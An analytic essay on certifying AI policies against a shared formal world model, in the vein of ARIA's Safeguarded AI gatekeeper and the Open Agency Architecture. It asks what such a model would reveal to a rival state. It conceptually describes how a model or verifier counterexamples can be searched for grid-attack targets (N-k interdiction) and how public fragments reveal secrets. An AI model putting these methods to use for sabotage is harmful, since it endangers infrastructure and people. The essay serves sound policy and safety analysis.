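# The secrecy costs of sharing a detailed world model with a geopolitical rival

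## Certifying an AI policy against a shared world model

Certification against a world model is a proposed way to make advanced AI systems safe. Before a system may act, someone must prove that its behaviour stays within agreed limits, using a formal description of how the world would respond (the world model). Engineers already do this on a small scale, for example with aircraft controllers. Some researchers have hoped to extend the method to very powerful AI, and to have several states agree on the world model so that each could check the others' systems as well as its own.

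A world model detailed enough to certify an AI policy against may also show where a state keeps its forces, how its infrastructure fails and what its economy can bear. Here, the owner is the state whose secrets are in the model, and the rival is the state that the proof has to convince. The secrecy cost is the harm the owner suffers from what the rival learns through the arrangement and would not have learned otherwise. Hardly anyone has written about this cost directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from cryptography, the formal verification of software and machines, arms control, and cases in which states exchanged data.

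### The definitions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups earlier proposals into one family and defines their common parts. A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. A world model is a formal description of how the world may change after each action. (Some neural networks that generate video are also called world models, but they are something different.) A specification states formally what the policy must achieve or must not cause. A verifier is a procedure that determines how far a policy meets a specification in a given world model. It produces checkable evidence, called a certificate.

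A proof that an AI system won't hurt anyone needs a world model to describe what the system's outputs do to people. Without one, a proof can only cover how the system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could show, for example, that a slight change to a photograph never changes the label the system gives it.

In symbols, let $S$ be the set of states the world can be in, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations the AI system can make. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the set of probability distributions over $X$, and $\mathcal{P}(X)$ for the set of all subsets of $X$. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies and $M$ the set of all world models. Then:

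- a policy is a function $\pi : (O \times A)^* \times O \to \Delta(A)$, which takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action;
- a world model is a function $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$, which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state;
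- a specification is a function $\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$, which gives each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1;
- a verifier is an algorithm $V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1])$, which computes that number or gives a range for it.

A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$ in which $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ lies in some permissible set. If $\psi$ is the probability that no disaster happens, the permissible values might range from 0.999999 to 1. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set such thresholds, ideally through collective deliberation.

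The certificate matters because a proof can be much easier to check than to find. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, draws on the older idea of a certifying algorithm, which gives enough extra information with its answer for a very simple program to confirm it. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone who has the factors 89 and 97 can confirm with one multiplication that the number is not prime. In the same way, a powerful but untrusted AI can search for the proof while people trust only the checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues say can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

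No checker of this kind can confirm that the model resembles the world. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof guarantees the safety of a deployed system. Two of them are that the verifier accepts only valid proofs and that the mathematical definitions capture what people mean by safety. If the definitions don't capture this, the theorem may be true but irrelevant to whether the system is safe.

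### A power grid with one secret in it

In an invented example, a region has 100 MW of electricity supply and 70 MW of ordinary demand. A secret military site there draws a further $L$ MW, where $L$ is a whole number from 0 to 30. The owner knows that $L$ is 25, but the rival does not. An AI system manages new equipment in the region, and its policy adds $x$ MW of load.

The grid copes as long as the total load is no more than the supply:

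$$70 + L + x \le 100, \quad \text{that is,} \quad L + x \le 30.$$

With $L = 25$, the largest safe addition is $x = 5$, which brings the load to exactly 100 MW. An addition of 6 MW brings it to 101 MW and overloads the grid.

The action is to add $x$ MW, and the world model takes the present state of the grid and that action and returns the new load. The specification $\psi(\pi, m)$ is 1 if the load stays within the supply and 0 otherwise, and only 1 is permissible. A certificate for $x = 5$ is little more than the sum $70 + 25 + 5 = 100$. Anyone who audits the model or reads the certificate sees the 25.

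### Why the model returns a set of distributions

For each action, the function $m$ returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, where many textbook models use a single distribution. The verifier must show that the policy meets the specification under every distribution in the set. A set is needed because some of the uncertainty is Knightian, the economists' term for uncertainty without usable frequencies. A grid operator knows roughly how often a given type of transformer fails, but nobody has a comparable record for estimating the power draw of one secret site.

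A model that gives a single distribution can conceal this ignorance. If an analyst who does not know $L$ believes the site is small, they might put 99 per cent of the probability on a draw of 10 MW or less. An added load of 20 MW then has at most a 1 per cent probability of overloading the grid, so the policy passes a specification that tolerates a 1 per cent risk. But the site actually draws 25 MW, which brings the total load to 115 MW and makes an overload certain. A model that admits every whole-number value of $L$ from 0 to 30 instead gives 31 distributions, each assigning probability 1 to a different value. A policy has to pass under all 31, and only $x = 0$ does.

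Treating all possibilities as equally likely avoids the choice for 31 whole numbers, but Dalrymple points out that it does not work in general, because many spaces of possibilities have no natural measure by which to call a distribution uniform. Human behaviour poses a further problem, because a model of a person that was both highly accurate and easy to understand would, as Dalrymple and colleagues remark, itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. It is more practical to have the model list a class of things that people might do, with or without probabilities, and have the verifier check the policy against each.

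A modeller can combine sets and probabilities, usually with a credal set, which contains all the distributions consistent with what is known and every mixture of them. The modeller can then give transformer failures their known frequencies and leave the site's unknown power draw as a range.

Testing a policy against a set of possibilities makes certification more cautious. If the set is too wide, nearly every policy fails, as in the example, where 5 MW of harmless load is refused. If it is too narrow, it may leave out the one possibility in which a policy's harm would appear. Much of the technical hope for these proposals depends on finding a width in between that stops dangerous policies and still lets useful ones pass. No one has yet shown that this is possible for a model close to the intended size.

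### The Open Agency Architecture

The idea that many parties should build and use one such model owes most to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 draft by David "davidad" Dalrymple, who later led the British programme. He aimed for an AI system strong enough to end the period of acute danger from AI without creating a worse danger of its own. Kolly and Segerie explained the plan at greater length in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* in April 2023, and Dalrymple proofread their text.

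AI services called modellers write the world model from scientific knowledge and data. People review and correct their work, much as programmers review each other's code. Version-control software records every change and who made it, which reviewers have approved each piece, where some reviewers defer to others, and where they agree to disagree. Other AI services, called elicitors, help the parties express their wishes in the model's formal language. Planning software then trains policies inside the model, and a verified simulator searches for ways each policy could go wrong.

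Different policies will suit different parties, so a bargaining solver calculates what each party would gain or lose from each policy and selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. The parties receive reports on the selected policy and on what would probably happen without it. They then use a collective procedure, such as a weighted majority vote, to decide whether to deploy the policy.

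The parties need not agree about how the world works. Kolly and Segerie quote an answer from Dalrymple saying that the scheme would accept separate goals, and even differing world models, from the participants. They expect the result to be more like a collection of models than a single one, since the sciences already contain competing theories. This fits the mathematics of sets, because a verifier can require a policy to pass in every model that any party takes seriously.

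The design can handle disagreement between the parties, but it has no component for a fact that one party knows and will not show to the others. Kolly and Segerie expect people to verify the model line by line. davidad cites Google's code base as evidence that review on this scale is possible, because at least three people have reviewed each of its several billion lines. But Google's reviewers all work for Google. If the reviewers of a world model come from rival states, some of them will be reading one state's contribution on behalf of its rival.

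It was also unclear who the parties would be. Kolly and Segerie ask whether they should be countries, religions, companies or even generations, and how much weight each should have. The roadmap in their text nevertheless ends with an international consortium, which Dalrymple wanted to see by 2029. In *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, to which he also contributed, Turan, Collins and colleagues proposed working towards this through smaller models of single domains that institutions could use immediately for their own decisions.

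### How much of the world the model has to cover

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system that are relevant to the specification, but not to be a complete model of the world. If the AI system only adds load to one grid, and the specification only forbids overload, a world model with four numbers is enough.

A world model needs more detail as the AI system's reach and the specification's breadth increase. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world, so a robust version of the rule would need a very detailed model. The task is far larger in the Open Agency Architecture, where the top-level policy might run for decades and build planet-scale infrastructure, and the specification is meant to keep humanity safe throughout. Such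 a policy could cause harm by disrupting power, transport, food supplies or finance, or by spreading disease. The model should include armed forces as well as hospitals, because people can die if the policy cuts off electricity to either or does something that armed forces mistake for the start of an attack.

These domains affect one another, so Dalrymple wanted models that connect them. A lockdown, for example, changes the demand on the power grid, and the development of a vaccine changes the course of an epidemic. Kolly and Segerie add that the model must work at several scales, from quantum chemistry upwards, but only where the finer scale matters. It would need the laws of chemistry for a room where a robot runs a chemistry experiment, but not for most rooms. Kolly and Segerie leave open how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the plan would have to simulate. Dalrymple hoped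 to keep the specification short, because he hypothesised that forbidding violations of the boundaries around people and groups would achieve most of the safety needed.

Errors in the model are another reason to add detail. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps in the model will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error probability of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent over a thousand steps. To keep it at 99 per cent, the error probability must fall to about one in a hundred thousand. Much of the conflict between safety and secrecy comes from the choice between two ways of reducing $\epsilon$. A modeller can add true detail, which may be secret, or widen the sets of distributions, which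 makes the verifier refuse more policies.

Critics have doubted that anyone could build such a model. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's view that it would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of their post found that comparison very implausible. To the more general objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on some assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system could reliably carry out elaborate dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough for accurate models to exist. This last argument is fair, but it supports only the existence of an accurate model. It doesn't show that people could read the model, much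 less that a state would let foreigners read it.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. The £59 million programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Its central element was the gatekeeper, a safeguard that lets an autonomous AI system act only with a certificate and within agreed specifications. Teams of people were to audit the underlying models, because trust in the whole system depends on those models.

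Dalrymple described the programme's software as the future platform for a global assurance mechanism, in which different actors could verify certificates from each other's AI systems to confirm that the systems complied with internationally agreed norms. He supported this with a simple game between two competitors, who each choose between safe designs and unconstrained AI. If safe designs take decades to develop and earn little in the meantime, neither side has a reason to hold back. If they take perhaps ten years and pay reasonably well along the way, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which restraint is each side's best choice provided that the other side shows restraint too. The model leaves out the secrecy a state loses if it has to open its infrastructure to a competitor in order to cooperate, and a large enough loss would reverse the result.

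The practical arrangements were more guarded than the vision. Dalrymple looked for partners particularly in friendly countries, those whose nationals Britain exempts from security vetting for research in sensitive technology. The basic tools were to be open to everyone, but teams that modelled particular industries could keep their models proprietary.

In November 2025 the programme changed direction. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He saw little point in paying a team to train specialised AI to write models and proofs, since ordinary AI systems would soon be able to do much of this. ARIA stopped that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into the tools. The applications also changed, from physical systems such as power grids to mainly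 cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's own page, gives as one reason that progress had refuted an original hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann has since become director, and Dalrymple remains as an adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and turns the programme towards making society more resilient. This judgement is about politics and timing, and does not change the technical idea. Work on the components continues. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), for example, argues for AI agents that learn a model of their surroundings in a form that formal methods can analyse. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active teams working on the theory of world models and certificates,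 and an open call for work on cybersecurity. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to understand and audit carefully. Those assumptions include the world model, which its owner has most reason to hide. Ammann lists this problem among the programme's open tasks. Organisations must be able to pass certificates to one another, and the recipient needs good reason to believe that a certificate concerns the system in question. In some settings, this must happen without exposing sensitive information. Ammann's examples are a regulator who accepts a company's safety case and a team that builds on another team's verified component. Rival states have the same need, with less goodwill and more to lose. Ammann points to zero-knowledge proofs, which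 prove a statement true without revealing anything else, and to confidential computing, which shields data while a computer works on it, but considers neither ready yet for a problem of this size and kind.

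## What a detailed world model would reveal to a rival

The power grid in the invented example contained one secret, how much electricity a military site used. A model of a whole country would contain many more, about military forces, infrastructure and the economy, and could also reveal what the owner's intelligence services know.

### Military dispositions

Armed forces use electricity, water, fuel and roads, so a model that predicts shortages of these has to include military use. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (Chio, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard kind of grid model, in which $p_i^d$ is the power consumed at bus $i$. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. If bus 12 supplies only an air base, $p_{12}^d$ is the base's power draw, and anyone who can read the model can look it up.

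Intelligence services have worked hard to get such numbers. The CIA wanted to know how much electricity Soviet atomic plants consumed, because a plant's output of fissile material is directly proportional to the power it uses. *Mission to Birch Woods*, a first-hand CIA account, describes a proposal to fly a bomber from Iran over the Urals and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. The Secretary of State refused permission in December 1949. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes a safer method. The agency's economists estimated the power generated in a region and subtracted ordinary consumption. In the invented example, subtracting 70 MW of ordinary consumption from a total load of 95 MW would reveal the site's 25 MW.

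Military sites can also stand out because they don't fit their surroundings. One of Lowenhaupt's colleagues could use a diagram of the Urals grid to suggest where three atomic complexes lay, because they had large substations that no city needed. In a freight model, a depot that receives more diesel than the local lorries could burn would stand out in the same way. A policy that runs for years also needs a model with regular updates, which can reveal more than a single version would. If the load at one base falls by 10 MW in the same week that it rises by 10 MW at another, a unit has probably moved.

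### Infrastructure vulnerabilities

When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines. If this pushes one of them past its thermal limit, the most power it can safely carry, protection equipment may disconnect that line too, spreading the failure.

Suppose the 95 MW in the example arrives over two identical lines, 47.5 MW on each. If each line has a thermal limit of 100 MW, the region keeps its power when either line is lost. If the limit is only 60 MW, losing one line overloads the other and the region loses power. A rival who knows the limit therefore knows whether cutting one line would cause a blackout. But the verifier needs the same number, or at least a bound on it, to certify that a policy won't cause one.

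Connecting the models of different domains, as Dalrymple proposed, would also reveal weak points that individual operators may not know about. If a gas field's pumps run on electricity and the local power station burns that gas, the loss of either can stop both. A safety auditor needs to see this link because a policy could set off the failure by accident, but a saboteur would want to see it in order to cause the failure deliberately.

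### Economic intelligence

A model of the economy has variables for stocks of fuel, food and other goods. Suppose that a country imports all its fuel and holds a reserve equal to 60 days of normal consumption. If sanctions cut imports by 40 per cent and consumption stays the same, the reserve lasts

$$\frac{60}{0.4} = 150 \text{ days}.$$

This would be very useful to a government planning sanctions, which could learn still more from the specification. If the specification forbids any policy that lets the reserve fall below 20 days, the owner presumably regards that level as the start of an emergency. Under the sanctions, the reserve would fall to that level after $(60-20)/0.4 = 100$ days.

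Bottlenecks show up in a model of production as goods with a single supplier or no substitute. If every transformer factory in the model buys its steel from one mill, the rival knows where an embargo would hurt most.

The bargaining solver in the Open Agency Architecture would also reveal the trade-offs its owner would accept. If the solver's figures for gains and losses imply that the owner would accept a 5 per cent fall in output to avoid a month of rationing, the rival's negotiators would know roughly what they could demand for lifting an embargo.

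### Intelligence sources

The owner may also have to describe the rival in the model, because the rival's forces might mistake a policy's actions for an attack. Each parameter in that description reveals what the owner knows and perhaps how the owner learned it. Lowenhaupt reports that by April 1959 the CIA had estimated the power supply of the Soviet uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 per cent. If the United States had entered this estimate in a shared model, Soviet readers would have learned that their censorship of the Urals grid had failed, and they could have tightened it. They might also have guessed from the margin of error that the figure came from outside analysis, since a spy with access to the plant's meters could have supplied a more precise one. The CIA classified Lowenhaupt's article as secret and did not release it until 1994.

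A rival can also learn from a wide range which of its attempts at concealment have worked. An owner could widen a range on purpose to hide how much it knows, but as with any wider range, more harmless policies would be refused.

The Open Agency Architecture's record of who wrote and approved each change could also reveal how information was collected. If someone at a signals intelligence agency wrote a figure about the rival's submarines, the record may do more damage than the figure, because it would suggest to the rival that its signals are being intercepted.

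### The model as an attack planner

A rival who steals a list of substations still has to work out which ones matter. With a model, a computer can do this by simulating different failures and comparing the results. Engineers already run such searches to find out which parts of a grid most need protection. In the standard method, called N-k interdiction, an imagined attacker disables $k$ of the grid's $N$ components and an imagined operator responds as well as possible. For power lines, Chio and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

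$$\mathcal{A}(k) = \max_{x}\ \mathcal{D}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij} = k, \qquad x_{ij} \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the attacker disables the line between buses $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. $\mathcal{D}(x)$ is the smallest amount of demand that the operator must leave unserved after rerouting power and adjusting the generators. The solution lists the $k$ lines whose loss would do the most damage.

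Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. A grid with 1,000 lines has about 166 million sets of three, and the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Chio and colleagues use an algorithm that avoids much of this work. It picks an attack, computes the operator's best response and uses the resulting power flows to estimate a ceiling on the damage that other attacks could do. It repeats this with the most promising remaining attack until the ceiling is close to the worst damage found so far.

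Chio and colleagues also include the failures that follow automatically, before operators can react. They treat the simulator of these failures as a black box, so the search needs only its outputs. A rival that could run such a component but not read it could therefore still use it to plan attacks.

Studies of this kind usually assume an attacker who knows the whole network. Chio and colleagues call this assumption conservative because it lets them explore the worst cases. A rival that held the owner's world model would come close to having that knowledge.

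A model of this sort caused a dispute in the United States. In early 2013 the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the national grid's reliability, told staff to identify critical substations and simulate their loss. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), a senior FERC official wrote that the analysis "actually approximates and optimizes attacks" and would give an attacker a road map. The chairman still presented it to industry and federal officials so that companies could protect their substations. In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* published the central finding. According to Courthouse News's summary, saboteurs could black out the entire country by destroying nine of its 55,000 substations.

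Officials then disagreed about how dangerous the analysis was. In April 2014 the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* (2014) reported that the department's experts thought at least one presentation should have been classified from the start. In August the department ruled that the material was unclassified, and the same experts now agreed. The analysis had assumed that the targeted power stations were running at peak, that all the relevant safety systems failed and that nobody could restore the substations. Even under those assumptions, the grid would have broken up into islands of power rather than going completely dark.

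The ruling is evidence against the most alarming reading of the study, but it is weaker evidence that such models are harmless, because officials also admitted to the inspector general that they were reluctant to classify material that industry needed to see. The analysis also seemed safe to release largely because its assumptions were unrealistic. A world model built for certification would have to represent safety systems and ordinary operating conditions accurately, so a rival could search it for attacks that would work under those conditions.

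Certification would also uncover some of the weaknesses a rival would otherwise have to search for. When a policy fails, a verifier can often produce a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the policy breaks the specification. Developers need counterexamples to correct their policies, but computer security researchers have also used them to find attacks. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) applied model checking, in which software searches a formal model for violations of a rule, to computer networks. It treated a successful intrusion as a violation of a safety rule, so each counterexample was a path an intruder could take to their goal. Security teams had previously drawn such paths by hand. Ordinary model checking stops at one counterexample, but *Scenario Graphs Applied to Security* (Wing, 2003) presented two algorithms that find all of them.

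These results concern computer networks, but the method needs only a formal model and a safety rule, and a certification scheme would have both. In the power-grid example, a policy that adds 6 MW fails, and the counterexample is the sum $70 + 25 + 6 = 101$. From this sum, a rival learns the secret site's draw, which it could otherwise only estimate from repeated refusals. It also learns that switching on 6 MW of extra load would overload the grid.

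*National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) discusses sabotage with a different technology, neural networks that learn to predict the physical world from video and other data. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published the report in July. Tran argues that getting access to an industrial control system is easier than understanding it well enough to cause a particular physical effect, which has sometimes taken states years. Networks trained on industrial data may shorten that work, and a robust one could also simulate failures that cascade from one system to another. Attackers would still have to study the particular target.

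Tran also describes how unreliable these networks still are. In one evaluation of models for driving and robotics, objects passed through barriers, and no model averaged more than 3 out of 4 on the safety criteria. A formal model made for certification would be more useful to an attacker because it would describe the actual plant or grid, and the owner would have worked hard to make it accurate.

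### The mosaic effect

An owner might try to protect its secrets by checking each item before adding it to the model. This may fail because of the mosaic effect, in which items that are harmless on their own reveal a secret when someone combines them.

The CIA's estimate for the uranium plant drew on a photograph that the magazine *Ogonëk* printed in July 1958. The Soviet authorities classified information about electricity in the Urals and censored everything published about it. The photograph showed the control room in Sverdlovsk, where a diagram of the regional grid covered the wall. Tape hid the names and meters, but Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once run the Boston area's grid from a similar room, recognised one station because he had seen the same arrangement of transmission lines in a Soviet trade journal.

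He worked outwards from that station. Reeves later told Lowenhaupt that he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. A book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of one power line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and found that the line ended at the uranium plant, not in Sverdlovsk as he had supposed. Photographs from spy balloons showed the routes of other lines. In July 1959 a U-2 spy plane photographed the plant, and the pictures showed that his estimate of its power use was only about 10 per cent too high.

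The censors had removed the names but left the pattern of connections, so someone who knew what to compare it with could still identify the missing names. A formal world model with its place names deleted would be open to the same kind of attack.

Reeves needed about eight months for the estimate, and few people could have done the work. AI systems that can read and compare thousands of documents make such projects quicker and allow a rival to pursue many at once. North American grid operators and utilities warn in their *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026) that disclosures which look low-risk individually may compound when someone applies advanced analysis to the accumulated data. They also cite an association of grid planners that told FERC in 2020 that advancing technology had made some of its grid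 data more useful to attackers. The petitioners want stricter rules, and they describe no case in which AI has combined harmless disclosures into a harmful one. Still, the Urals case makes their warning plausible, because Reeves was limited mostly by time.

As the rival's AI gets better at analysis, it can reconstruct more facts from public sources, and the owner loses little secrecy by including those facts in a shared model. The former FERC chairman made a similar argument when he told the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that he considered the substation study unclassified because it drew on public sources. But the senior official who called the study a road map pointed out that the analysis did not exist outside the commission. The ranking of targets was new even where every input was public.

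### What the law already forbids

American law protects some of this material as critical energy infrastructure information. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines this as specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about critical infrastructure. The information must also give details about the production or supply of energy, be potentially useful to someone planning an attack, be exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, and go beyond the infrastructure's general location. A grid model detailed enough for certification would probably qualify.

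Under the rule, FERC gives the information to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement, once its staff have verified that they are legitimate and pose no security risk. An auditor working for a rival state would probably fail that check.

The category also has a large gap because it covers only information that a federal agency has produced or received. Grid operators, developers and consultants exchange much of the same data among themselves under what the petitioners call a patchwork of inconsistent requirements. FERC has not updated its rule since 2016. The petitioners also ask FERC whether information should lose its protected status early if it is sufficiently aggregated or de-identified. The answer would affect any plan to share a simplified model.

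A separate American programme, set out in the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), prohibits some data transactions with countries of concern and people under their control, and restricts others. The department's *Data Security* page describes the programme as effectively export controls. As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of countries of concern* listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The programme covers bulk sensitive personal data and government-related data, so it would apply more readily to the location records behind a traffic model than to the thermal limit of a power line. It is also directed at commercial dealings, so it is a poor guide to what the government itself could share under a treaty.

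Chinese law restricts more economic information. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets about economic and social development as well as defence. The Data Security Law of 2021 creates a category of important data, which organisations can generally send abroad only after a government security assessment, and a stricter category of core data, which includes data bearing on the lifelines of the economy. Under the Surveying and Mapping Law, foreigners need official approval and a Chinese partner to survey in China. A rival's inspectors could not lawfully survey the ground to check a model's map of China without the Chinese government's approval.

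## The argument that certification costs secrecy

Laws against handing over such data matter only if certification really requires a state to hand it over. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. To certify a consequential policy, a verifier needs a world model that is detailed in the domains the policy affects.
2. Some of those details are valuable to a rival.
3. The rival will trust the certificate only if it can see the model.

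If all three are true, an owner must give up secrets to obtain a certificate that its rival trusts. All three are true in the power-grid example, where nobody can check the certificate without seeing the secret site's power draw.

Each remedy works only if one of the premises is false. For trusted intermediaries and proofs about a hidden model, it is premise 3, because these remedies are meant to convince the rival without showing it the model. For blurring and exclusion, it is premise 1, because a verifier would have to manage with less detail. A government might also reject premise 2 and share the whole model, on the grounds that its rivals already know most of what is in it.

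Discussion of the Open Agency Architecture barely touched on this conflict. In 2023 a reader of Kolly and Segerie's explanation asked whether building the models through an open, multilateral process would help outsiders train more capable AI. Kolly, who posts as Gabin, replied that the models did not need to be open and public, and probably shouldn't be. Kolly added that keeping them closed makes international work harder, since a project that invites many researchers also has to stop anyone from stealing or publishing the model. An open model might be acceptable if no other group could afford to train an AI in it.

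Kolly was thinking of outsiders who might take the model. A rival state that takes part in the project is a harder case, because a ban on publication would not stop a participant from reading the model. In the same reply, Kolly guessed that the plan would need detailed models of physics and chemistry but could use coarser ones of economics and politics. That would weaken premise 1 for economic secrets, though Kolly called this picture of Dalrymple's view very simplified and probably wrong.

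### Measuring the secrecy cost

How much a rival would gain from the model depends on what it knows already. For each secret $i$ in the model, let $p_i$ be the probability that the rival knows it or would learn it without the arrangement. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the rival learns it with the arrangement, and $\ell_i$ the owner's loss if it does. The secrecy cost is then

$$C = \sum_{i} (q_i - p_i)\,\ell_i.$$

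Suppose the discovery of a military site would cost its owner 100 units. If the rival already knows of the site with probability 0.9, disclosing it costs at most $(1 - 0.9) \times 100 = 10$. If that probability is 0.1, disclosure costs up to 90. An arrangement that hides the site but leaks enough to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 costs 20.

Under the formula, the secrecy cost of sharing a model can be high even if the rival already knows most of it. Suppose a model contains 1,000 facts and the rival already knows 990 of them. Those 990 add nothing to the cost, but if the other ten are like the obscure site, disclosing them can add as much as 900 in total.

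An owner would find these probabilities hard to estimate. For example, Soviet officials who trusted their censorship of the Urals grid would have counted disclosing a figure as almost a full loss, even if the CIA had already estimated it. The owner must also allow for better AI in the future. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a monitored state has to consider what its adversary may later use such AI to infer from stored data.

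To allow for the mosaic effect, the owner can count an inference from several facts, such as a ranking of critical substations, as a secret in its own right. Knowing also differs from suspecting. A rival that is 90 per cent sure of a site's location may not dare to attack it until the model removes the doubt, and the owner could then lose far more than 10 per cent of the secret's value.

### Why states hide their strength

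The best-known account of why states keep military secrets comes from Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which asks why rational governments ever fight when both sides could save the cost of a war by agreeing beforehand on its likely result. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 dollars, and a war would cost each of them 20 dollars. If both think the odds are even, each expects $0.5 \times 100 - 20 = 30$ dollars from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. But if each is certain of winning, each expects 80 dollars from fighting, and no split of the 100 dollars can give both that much.

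Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds of winning a war. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not, and sharing it could prevent a war. States still withhold such information because they also want a good bargain. A state can gain by exaggerating its strength, so its rival has little reason to believe what it says. A state may also have real strengths that it would lose by revealing them.

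Japan faced both problems before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it less likely to win. A world model that Russia could audit would have made Japan's claim believable, but only by revealing how Japan planned to win.

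Disclosure could also make peace itself less stable. Let $x$ be the rival's share of what the two states dispute, with the whole worth 1. Let $p_f$ be the rival's probability of winning a war if it attacks first and $p_s$ its probability if the owner does, and let $c_R$ and $c_O$ be the costs of war to the rival and the owner. In Fearon's analysis, neither side has a reason to attack only if

$$p_f - c_R < x < p_s + c_O.$$

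With $p_f = 0.6$, $p_s = 0.4$ and costs of 0.2 each, any share for the rival between 0.4 and 0.6 keeps the peace. If the owner's model shows the rival how to black out the owner's grid in a surprise attack, $p_f$ could rise to, say, 0.85. The rival would then attack unless it got more than 0.65, and the owner would attack rather than concede more than 0.6, so no settlement would hold. Fearon had geography and military technology in mind, so applying the result to a disclosed grid model extends his argument, but the mathematics is the same.

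All this supports premise 2 for military dispositions and for weak points an attacker could use. It supports the premise much less for fuel stocks or freight, which matter in a war only indirectly. Fearon also treats each state as a single rational actor, and he acknowledges that no one had worked out the theory of how hidden capabilities lead to war.

### When revealing a secret pays

Some secrets are worth more once a rival knows them, because a weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. But *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses military capabilities that may stop working when an adversary learns of them. In the 1960s, for example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

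Green and Long propose that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability consider how unique it is and how easily the adversary could counter it. When Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released its intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to expose Moscow's lies about the incident. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence forces would have been slow and reluctant to change their procedures. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) describes the same pattern in long peacetime rivalries: states are more likely to reveal a capability that can be duplicated and that the adversary may be unable to counter.

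The loss $\ell_i$ from such a disclosure is small and may even be negative. A state with a robust power grid might discourage sabotage by proving that the grid survives the loss of any one line. But a state with a fragile grid gains nothing by revealing its fragility. How long such a weakness needs protection depends on how quickly the owner can repair it. Engineers may be able to reinforce a weak line within a month, whereas a badly placed substation may remain a target for decades.

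Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can reveal some things while concealing others. For example, a navy can convince others that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the missile's technical data. Holmes was writing about weapons, but proofs about a hidden model would similarly show the result and keep the detail secret.

Green and Long also recommend deception. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. An owner could not safely do the same with a world model, because false details would undermine the certificates that relied on them. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses the risk that clandestine technology spreads, and a model shared by a consortium of states could likewise reach more than one rival. The owner would then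 have to add up the secrecy cost for each of them.

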